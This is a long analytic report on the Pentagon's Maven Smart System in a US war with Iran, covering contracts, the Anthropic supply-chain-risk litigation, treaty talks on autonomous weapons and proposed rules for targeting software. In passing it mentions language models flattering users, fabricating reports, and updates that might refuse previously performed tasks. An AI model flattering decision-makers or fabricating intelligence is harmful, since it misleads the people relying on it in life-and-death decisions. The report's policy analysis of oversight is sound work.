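Officials told Klare that Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, so AI deserves some credit for the damage to Iran's forces, but public evidence doesn't show how much. Cooper never mentions AI in his detailed written testimony on the campaign, although he had praised it in March. He told the senators that the results came from months of planning and "decades of experience".

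It is just as uncertain whether AI deserves blame for the outcome. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in Iran, "even AI-aided". If air power has often failed to force governments to give in, as he says, its failure in Iran can be explained without AI. On this point, the software can be faulted only for not fixing an old problem.

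Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, separates operations from strategy and thinks AI is unfit for strategy because language models lack a deep understanding of the world, do badly in new situations and tend to flatter their users. The first two objections get weaker as the models improve. Flattery would be a serious danger if a president asked a chatbot whether a war would go well, but no public evidence shows that American leaders based their strategy on such an answer.

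AI could have contributed less directly, by making leaders overconfident. If officials told Trump before the war that MSS would let them destroy Iran's forces in a few weeks, and he concluded that Iran would then give in, the software's speed helped produce a bad decision. Records of the prewar briefings would show whether officials made that argument. Without those records, Trump's forecast of four to five weeks is weak evidence that they did, because leaders expected short wars long before they had AI. O'Connor's sources thought the systems had largely worked, although his headline says AI "betrayed" the war.

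## Defense AI money and contracts after the war began

The Pentagon committed to MSS before anyone could judge the results in Iran. It raised the limit on Palantir's contract in 2025, and nine days into the war its second-ranking official ordered the department to make the software permanent. The language models inside MSS have changed more than the platform has. President Trump banned Claude the day before the war began, and the Pentagon has since replaced it with other companies' models.

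### Ceilings, requests and spending

Four kinds of figures come up in discussions of Maven's cost:

- A ceiling is the most the government can order under a contract. It doesn't have to order that much.
- A request is what the president asks Congress to provide for the coming fiscal year, which starts on 1 October.
- An appropriation is a law in which Congress provides money, and the amount may be higher or lower than the request.
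- Spending is what the Pentagon actually pays.

Suppose a contract has a ceiling of $1.3 billion. The Pentagon requests $400 million for the year, Congress appropriates $300 million, and the company has received $200 million by the end of the year. A headline could use any of these numbers, even though the company has received only $200 million.

The Pentagon signed a five-year MSS contract with Palantir in May 2024, with a ceiling of $480 million. The contract initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands, including CENTCOM, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A year later, officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because they expected more demand. If the Pentagon used all of it, spending would average about $260 million a year over five years. CSIS describes the larger figure as the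 ceiling for Maven generally and says MSS work came under that contract only in fall 2025, so some of the increase may have been for other parts of the program.

The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system. That is more than the whole Maven ceiling through 2029. But CSIS doesn't say how the money would be split between the two systems, so the request doesn't show how much the cost of MSS has grown.

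The 2027 defense appropriation bill was still in Congress at the end of July, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that in late September, lawmakers were still considering AI Arsenal, a separate program to build government-owned data centers. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said the Pentagon needs the centers because it can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center.

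### Feinberg's memo

On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that status was as permanent as a Pentagon program could get, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

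The four-page memo set almost two dozen tasks. Besides moving management of MSS to the Pentagon's AI office, Feinberg ordered officials to transfer all MSS contracts to an existing Army purchasing agreement. He also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, for a plan to speed up CJADC2, the effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. MSS might eventually move to an office running that effort.

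MSS's new status as a program of record makes it harder to drop, because commands will plan their training and staffing around it. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* slightly overstates the effect when it describes the memo as locking in long-term use of Palantir's technology. Congress still has to provide the money each year, and the Pentagon has canceled programs of record before.

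### The terms Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

Anthropic already offered the military looser terms than it offered commercial customers. These terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

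That fall, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

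Defense Secretary Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If so, this was a serious practical problem, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits.

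Anthropic's limit on using Claude for autonomous warfare probably wouldn't have affected MSS in Iran, where officials say people approved every target.

### The ban and the six-month phase-out

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

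The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already used it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

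US forces attacked Iran the following morning. The phase-out period covered the first 38 days of the war, so the forces could keep using Claude in MSS after the president had ordered them to stop.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile and warned that the company might disable or change Claude during a war. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official letter, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

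### Two laws and two courts

The government normally uses the supply chain label for companies that an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage government systems. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which applies to national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
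| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the Pentagon |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The first two rulings were temporary. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, Lin stopped the agencies in the case from enforcing the ban. The appeals court in Washington then refused to suspend the other label, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The war influenced this decision because the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

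MeriTalk reported in April that under the two rulings, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude only for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

In a much broader ruling in August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Section 3252 defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left only its argument that it couldn't trust the company.

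Lin thought the government's behavior undercut that argument. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before calling Anthropic a threat. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, which has a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the ruling. The two judges in the majority read the law as covering the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might "manipulate" a product so that it stops performing a function. Anthropic answered that it had no remote off switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version,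 and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something deliberately deceptive, because the same definition lists acts such as sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk getting the same label.

The two rulings on what counts as a supply chain risk are compatible because the laws define the term differently, but the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin had found illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny. The appeals court also held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its side.

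The majority's point about new versions is reasonable, since an update could refuse tasks that the previous model performed. But any AI supplier's update could do the same, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. The risk was greater with Anthropic mainly because the Pentagon had no other language model ready for its classified networks.

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The lawsuits are about whether the government can also label a company a security risk and stop contractors from using its products.

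On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Congress might also act. The appropriation bill pending in July would bar the government from labeling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

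### What replaced Claude in MSS

Claude is no longer in MSS. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. About 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved by then, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. That would be slightly past the 180-day limit that the Pentagon's chief information officer set in early March.

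By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A federal court ruling in September allows it to continue excluding them, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker xAI, have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) found that AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

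Michael named ChatGPT and Grok as the models now available to Maven users. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He gave no test results, and he had a reason to make these claims because he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute.

Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Palantir markets its software as working with any model. If he is right, this supports the view that Claude was a replaceable part of MSS and that the detectors, databases and target board mattered more.

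### More users and foreign partners

MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Mazol said the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by late September, and linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury. Every combatant command was using MSS by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

The numbers don't show that the war sped up this growth. Palantir said the user base had been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September. The actual January figure fits the trend, and the September figure may be a little below it.

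Stanley's testimony makes the timing of the growth less clear, because he also put the number at just over 50,000 in May. If he and Mazol were both right, MSS gained hardly any users during the first 38 days, and nearly all the growth came afterward. Stanley may have been using an old figure. None of these counts shows how many people use the software regularly.

Other countries also use MSS. NATO picked it for military planning in 2025, almost a year before the war. CENTCOM has also announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, the first the US military has set up with a single foreign country, according to The Washington Institute. CENTCOM has reportedly used a "Maven-like tool" to help Saudi Arabia develop targets and share intelligence against the Houthis in Yemen. American staff may have run the software and passed on the results, so this doesn't mean Saudi Arabia has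 bought MSS.

### Which decisions the war caused

Most of the important decisions were made or under way before the war began. The Pentagon raised the contract ceiling nine months before the first strike, and Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms seven weeks before it. The dispute with Anthropic grew out of negotiations that began in fall 2025.

Feinberg's memo came out nine days into the war, but he could hardly have planned so many tasks for so many offices in that time. Burger had expected the change because of the earlier contract increases. Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that the memo continued "things that were already happening", though the Trump administration wanted them to go much faster. Palantir had said in 2024 that the part of Maven run by NGA was already a program of record. The war may have affected when Feinberg signed the memo, or made it easier to get others to agree.

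The 2027 request was probably also well advanced by February, because the Pentagon spends many months preparing its budget. The war may still have raised the amount for MSS. An earlier draft of the budget would show whether it did.

The war more clearly affected the Anthropic case, where the appeals court cited the fighting when it refused to suspend the label. It also gave officials a new argument for spending. At a conference in September, while Congress was considering the 2027 budget, Stanley credited MSS with helping to strike the 13,000 targets and called this "data-centric warfare".

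### The case for paying for MSS

The best argument for the new status is that US forces were already relying on MSS without the support an established program gets. Emelia Probasco, whose study of the 18th Airborne Corps traced the system's early growth, told DefenseScoop that the military services don't take on training and maintenance until a system becomes a program of record. As a result, MSS lacked a formal training program and enough computing power. Critics who worry about officers approving targets they don't understand should want better training too.

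Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear responsibility for how well the software performs. If he keeps that promise, the Pentagon could finally measure error rates. Stanley said MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), so the transition could also save money if the Pentagon stops paying for the old systems.

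### The case against, and reliance on Palantir

Michael admitted that relying on a single language model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He now wants several models, so that the Pentagon can switch if one supplier falls behind or won't agree to terms. But they all run inside MSS, which depends on Palantir.

Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was. The Pentagon took about six months to move nearly all its classified work off Claude, but according to Stanley, connecting the data and systems behind MSS took seven years. A new supplier would have to rebuild those connections, and more than 100,000 people would have to learn new software. This gives Palantir a strong position in price negotiations.

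A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the main platform for command and control across the services, it would lock the Pentagon in for a decade. The official supported many of Feinberg's proposals and said the outcome would depend on how well the Pentagon carried them out.

Palantir responds that MSS is open to other companies' software. In March it gave an example of MSS taking in detections from another company's AI system. This openness makes it easier to replace a detector or a language model, but not the platform itself. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by making sure it owns the ontology and the records of past targets, and can export them in a form a competitor could use.

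Burger also raised concerns about the close relationship between Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, and Vice President JD Vance. That is a good reason to examine the contracts carefully, but not evidence that the relationship influenced them. The Pentagon signed the first MSS contract under the Biden administration.

The former official suspected that rushing the transition had left security flaws. Probasco, who thinks highly of MSS, called the timeline "aggressive" and feared that more bureaucracy could stifle the quick changes that had made MSS popular. In April 2025 Congress's audit office found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and wasn't tracking progress toward specific goals.

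The money could also go to the wrong problem. The pace of strikes in Iran seems to have depended more on weapons, aircraft and the number of targets worth hitting than on how fast software could propose them. The Minab strike exposed a shortage of people checking old records. Stanley said the Pentagon was now "really good" at AI for tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains for a war lasting months. Spending on MSS could help if it goes toward logistics, better databases and training for the people who review targets, but the $2.3 billion figure doesn't show how much would go to them.

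## The dispute over international rules for military AI

Governments have been discussing limits on lethal autonomous weapons for 13 years, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). But the Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, so CENTCOM could probably have used it against Iran as it did even under a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The treaty has 128 member countries, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). In November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding text on autonomous weapons. Three days later Iran's ambassador complained to the UN Security Council about Maven, although such a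 text would hardly have applied to it.

Chatham House distinguishes between an AI system's capabilities and the rules for how people use it. Weapons treaties mostly deal with capabilities, but a rule for the Maven Smart System (MSS) would have to cover how a headquarters works.

### What existing law covers

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to AI-assisted attacks, and the UN mission reached its finding on Minab without any special rule about AI.

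Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Missiles clearly need such a review, but it is less clear whether software that ranks targets does. The software changes how a military fights, but a government can classify it as an information system and skip the review.

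No treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or an acceptable error rate for targeting software. No treaty requires a military to keep records of what the software recommended or show them to anyone, either. General AI laws add little, because the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defense.

### The case for a binding treaty

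In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects the user can't predict well enough and weapons designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to limit where, when and against what a military could use them.

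Midway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 governments favored a binding text.

A treaty could ease armies' fear of falling behind their enemies. If one army waits for a person to approve each shot and its enemy doesn't, the more careful army may lose. Neither wants to accept the limit alone, but each might accept it if the other did too. A treaty is also harder to abandon than a Pentagon directive.

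Opponents reply that the countries most likely to use these weapons won't join. The history of land mines supports both sides. After the CCW failed to ban antipersonnel mines, supporters of a ban negotiated a treaty outside it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined and the legal trade in these mines largely stopped, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on military AI could similarly change what most governments consider acceptable without binding the ones with the most advanced software.

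### Principles without legal force

The United States once led the effort to write voluntary principles. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. The declaration covers military AI in general, including software like MSS. It asks governments to make systems auditable by their own defense staff and to train users to guard against automation bias.

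Chatham House argued a month into the war that a binding framework was unlikely soon. It said militaries still had their own reasons to write rules, since relying too much on AI could lead them to hit the wrong targets. It suggested that governments, militaries, companies and researchers work out together which tasks people and software each do better, and how to monitor malfunctions. It also welcomed a December 2025 UN resolution on military AI, which encouraged further discussions, including a three-day meeting planned for June 2026.

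Voluntary rules are quicker to write than treaties, and officers who know how a target board works can include details that diplomats would miss. But a government can drop voluntary rules just as quickly. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by 90 percent without needing any other country's consent.

Self-interest also gives civilians only limited protection. A commander doesn't want to waste a missile on a school, but he may accept the risk if the checks that would prevent one such mistake also delay hundreds of useful strikes, and the people in the school have no say in his decision.

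### The American preference for existing law

The US government now opposes new international controls. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. The US also rejected international controls on AI at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The September meeting was about AI in general, so China's position there doesn't show that it would accept limits on its own targeting software.

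The United States has long held that the law of war already applies to AI, and that each country can handle the details through its own policies. The strike on the school in Minab gives this view some support. The law already protected the school and required planners to verify what the building was, which they reportedly failed to do. The database would still have been out of date under a rule about AI. Rules about particular technologies also go out of date. For example, a treaty written in 2017 about object detectors might not have covered language models at all.

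The military usually judges its own conduct. The law requires "feasible" precautions, but often only the headquarters that skipped a check knows whether it had time to do it. The Pentagon still hasn't released its Minab investigation, and existing law doesn't give the victims' families or UN investigators a right to see the MSS logs. A new record-keeping rule could make it easier to tell whether a military had met its basic duties, without changing those duties.

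### How could anyone verify the use of software?

Inspectors would learn much less from examining a copy of MSS than they do from counting missile silos by satellite or testing a chemical plant for traces of nerve agent, because the software alone doesn't show how officers use it. Two headquarters could run the same version, with officers at one opening the original images and rejecting a fifth of the targets while officers at the other approve everything on the screen. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into one that picks its own targets.

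Inspectors would therefore need records of how people used the software. The records would include target lists and information that could reveal intelligence sources, which no government would give to a rival.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. A headquarters could log each approval, calculate the hash of each log entry and send only the hashes to an outside body. The hashes wouldn't reveal the targets. If a strike hit a school, the headquarters could show investigators the log entry for that strike, and the investigators could recalculate its hash and compare it with the one sent earlier to check that nobody had edited the entry.

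This wouldn't prove the original entry was true, and a government could still refuse to show it. But a refusal would be harder to explain if everyone knew the record existed, and a strike with no matching hash would raise questions.

Verification is a much smaller obstacle to national rules, because an American inspector with a security clearance could read the logs directly without any foreign government seeing them.

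### How the Geneva talks ended

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the week.

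| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
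| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" means governments have not committed to bargaining over a treaty. They can elaborate an instrument for years and end up with a list of recommendations. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

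Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but his account of the last night is mostly about Russia. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, and it objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". He says the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week, as it had weakened an expert report in September, but he does not specify which changes it asked for. He favors a treaty, and some of his account is secondhand because the talks were closed. Mills adds that Israel also opposed binding rules.

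It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have blocked a treaty alone. With Russia refusing even to negotiate, it didn't have to.

After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, warned about autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle". That wording comes close to including MSS. But every version of the proposal was about autonomous weapons, so a binding protocol would not have applied to MSS unless negotiators had defined autonomy very broadly.

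Supporters could now negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on land mines, and Løvold thinks they will have to. A separate treaty wouldn't need Russian or American approval, and its drafters could choose to include targeting software. Including it might drive away some supporters, because many of those governments may want tools like Maven for their own forces, and NATO already has a version.

### Iran at the Security Council

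The Security Council met on 24 November to discuss AI, drones and other new technology. Gholamhossein Darzi, Iran's ambassador, said US forces had used Maven and Claude to analyze intelligence, rank targets and supply coordinates, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. He said they had used AI to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

Stanley had already given those figures in his June court statement about Grok, so Darzi was mostly repeating what the Pentagon had said. His account of what the software did also closely resembles earlier press reports about Maven. The speech therefore adds little evidence about how US forces used AI.

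Darzi accused the United States of "deliberate attacks against civilians" and said individuals should face criminal charges. By contrast, the UN mission found that US forces knowingly took a risk at Minab, not that they intended to kill children. Darzi also said that using advanced technology or private companies didn't excuse either government. He demanded full compensation, according to Коммерсантъ's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране* (2026), and urged the UN to regulate military AI, according to RT en Español's *Irán acusa a EE.UU. ante la ONU de usar IA* (2026).

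He is right that using AI doesn't reduce a government's responsibility. But his speech was never likely to lead to a Council resolution against the United States, because the United States can veto any resolution.

Russia also warned the UN about AI in war, days after refusing to negotiate in Geneva. The summary of a Russian television report, *Россия предупредила ООН об угрозе применения искусственного интеллекта в войнах* (Балачандран, 2026), calls the Minab strike the best-known example of the danger. No public finding shows that AI chose the school hit in that strike.

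India called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). This is a much weaker demand than calling for a treaty, and the Pentagon says it already has human oversight. In 2023, India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

Guterres again called for urgent talks on a binding instrument (Deeb, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, 2026). He told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The Council has a new informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November. An informal group can't impose rules, but it could examine targeting software without waiting for the CCW.

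### Which calls did the war prompt?

Most of the calls for a treaty came before the war. Guterres set his 2026 deadline in 2023, and the 156 countries voted three months before the first strike. They might well have pushed for a treaty in Geneva even if the United States had not attacked Iran.

The war clearly prompted Iran's demands, the Russian broadcaster's use of Minab and the letters in which members of Congress asked whether AI had helped choose the school as a target. These calls focus much more on targeting software. Most also come from governments at war or at odds with the United States, or from the opposition party in Congress, so American officials can dismiss them more easily.

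The war may have had a smaller effect on opinion in other countries. Measuring it would require comparing governments' statements about decision-support software before and after February. Counting treaty supporters would not reveal the effect, because most of them had already taken positions on autonomous weapons.

### A survey in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of public opinion on a wider range of military AI. In January 2026, a month before the war, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

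The respondents judged six uses of AI, three with lethal force and three without. In each group, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted by itself in the third. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as the AI became more autonomous. AI that used lethal force entirely by itself had the least support in every country.

Seeing AI as generally beneficial was the strongest predictor of support across the six military uses. People with hawkish foreign policy views were also more supportive. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions mattered much more for the fully autonomous lethal weapon than for the other uses.

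People who saw AI as risky were somewhat more supportive of military AI, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary, perhaps because they expect other countries to build it anyway. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with more support, which fits that explanation.

The survey helps explain why campaigners talk about killer robots, the use of AI that people like least. A campaign against decision-support software would start with less public sympathy. But the survey is weak evidence of what people think about an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, because respondents who accept AI advice on lethal force may be imagining someone who reads the file carefully.

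The survey also can't show whether Minab changed anyone's mind, though repeating the same questions now would help. It doesn't represent world opinion, because the sample left out Iran, Israel, Russia, India, and all of Africa and Latin America.

### Rules written for targeting software

A country could regulate its own targeting software without a treaty. The simplest rule would require the military to log how people and software handled each target. MSS already tracks targets on its board, so this should take little extra work. The rule would also have to set who can read the logs and how long the military must keep them, or they may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

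A minimum review time of 30 minutes per target, for example, would require 171 hours of work a day at the campaign's average of 342 targets, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets on the first day would require about 63 people. CENTCOM could surely find that many, but a mobile launcher may be gone in half an hour. The rule therefore makes more sense for planned targets, especially if the reviewing officer also has to record what she checked.

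An expiry date on target intelligence would address Minab more directly. If nobody had confirmed a building's use within a set period, the software could take it off the strike list until someone did. A commander could still overrule this, but only by signing a written reason. Senior officials then couldn't simply have ignored the reported warnings about old intelligence, because someone would have had to act to put the target back.

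Better tracking of civilian harm would show whether any of these rules worked. If harm assessments also recorded what technology had helped choose the target, the military could compare strikes on targets nominated by software with strikes on targets nominated by people. The comparison would need care, because staff might use software more for hurried or difficult targets.

The bipartisan House bill from July takes another approach by requiring a non-AI source to confirm AI-generated targets. This would protect against a detector that misidentifies a tractor as a launcher, or a language model that fabricates a report. It would also stop a headquarters from using one AI system to confirm another's mistake.

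Lawmakers would have to define both terms carefully. A building that analysts entered in a database decades ago isn't obviously an AI-generated target, even if MSS later ranked it and matched it with a missile. Many ordinary sources, such as drone video that a detector has labeled, also pass through AI at some point.

The bill might not have saved the school in Minab. If the target came from the old database, as officials' accounts suggest, the requirement might never have applied. If it had applied, a commander could have met it by checking the official record, which was a non-AI source but was wrong.
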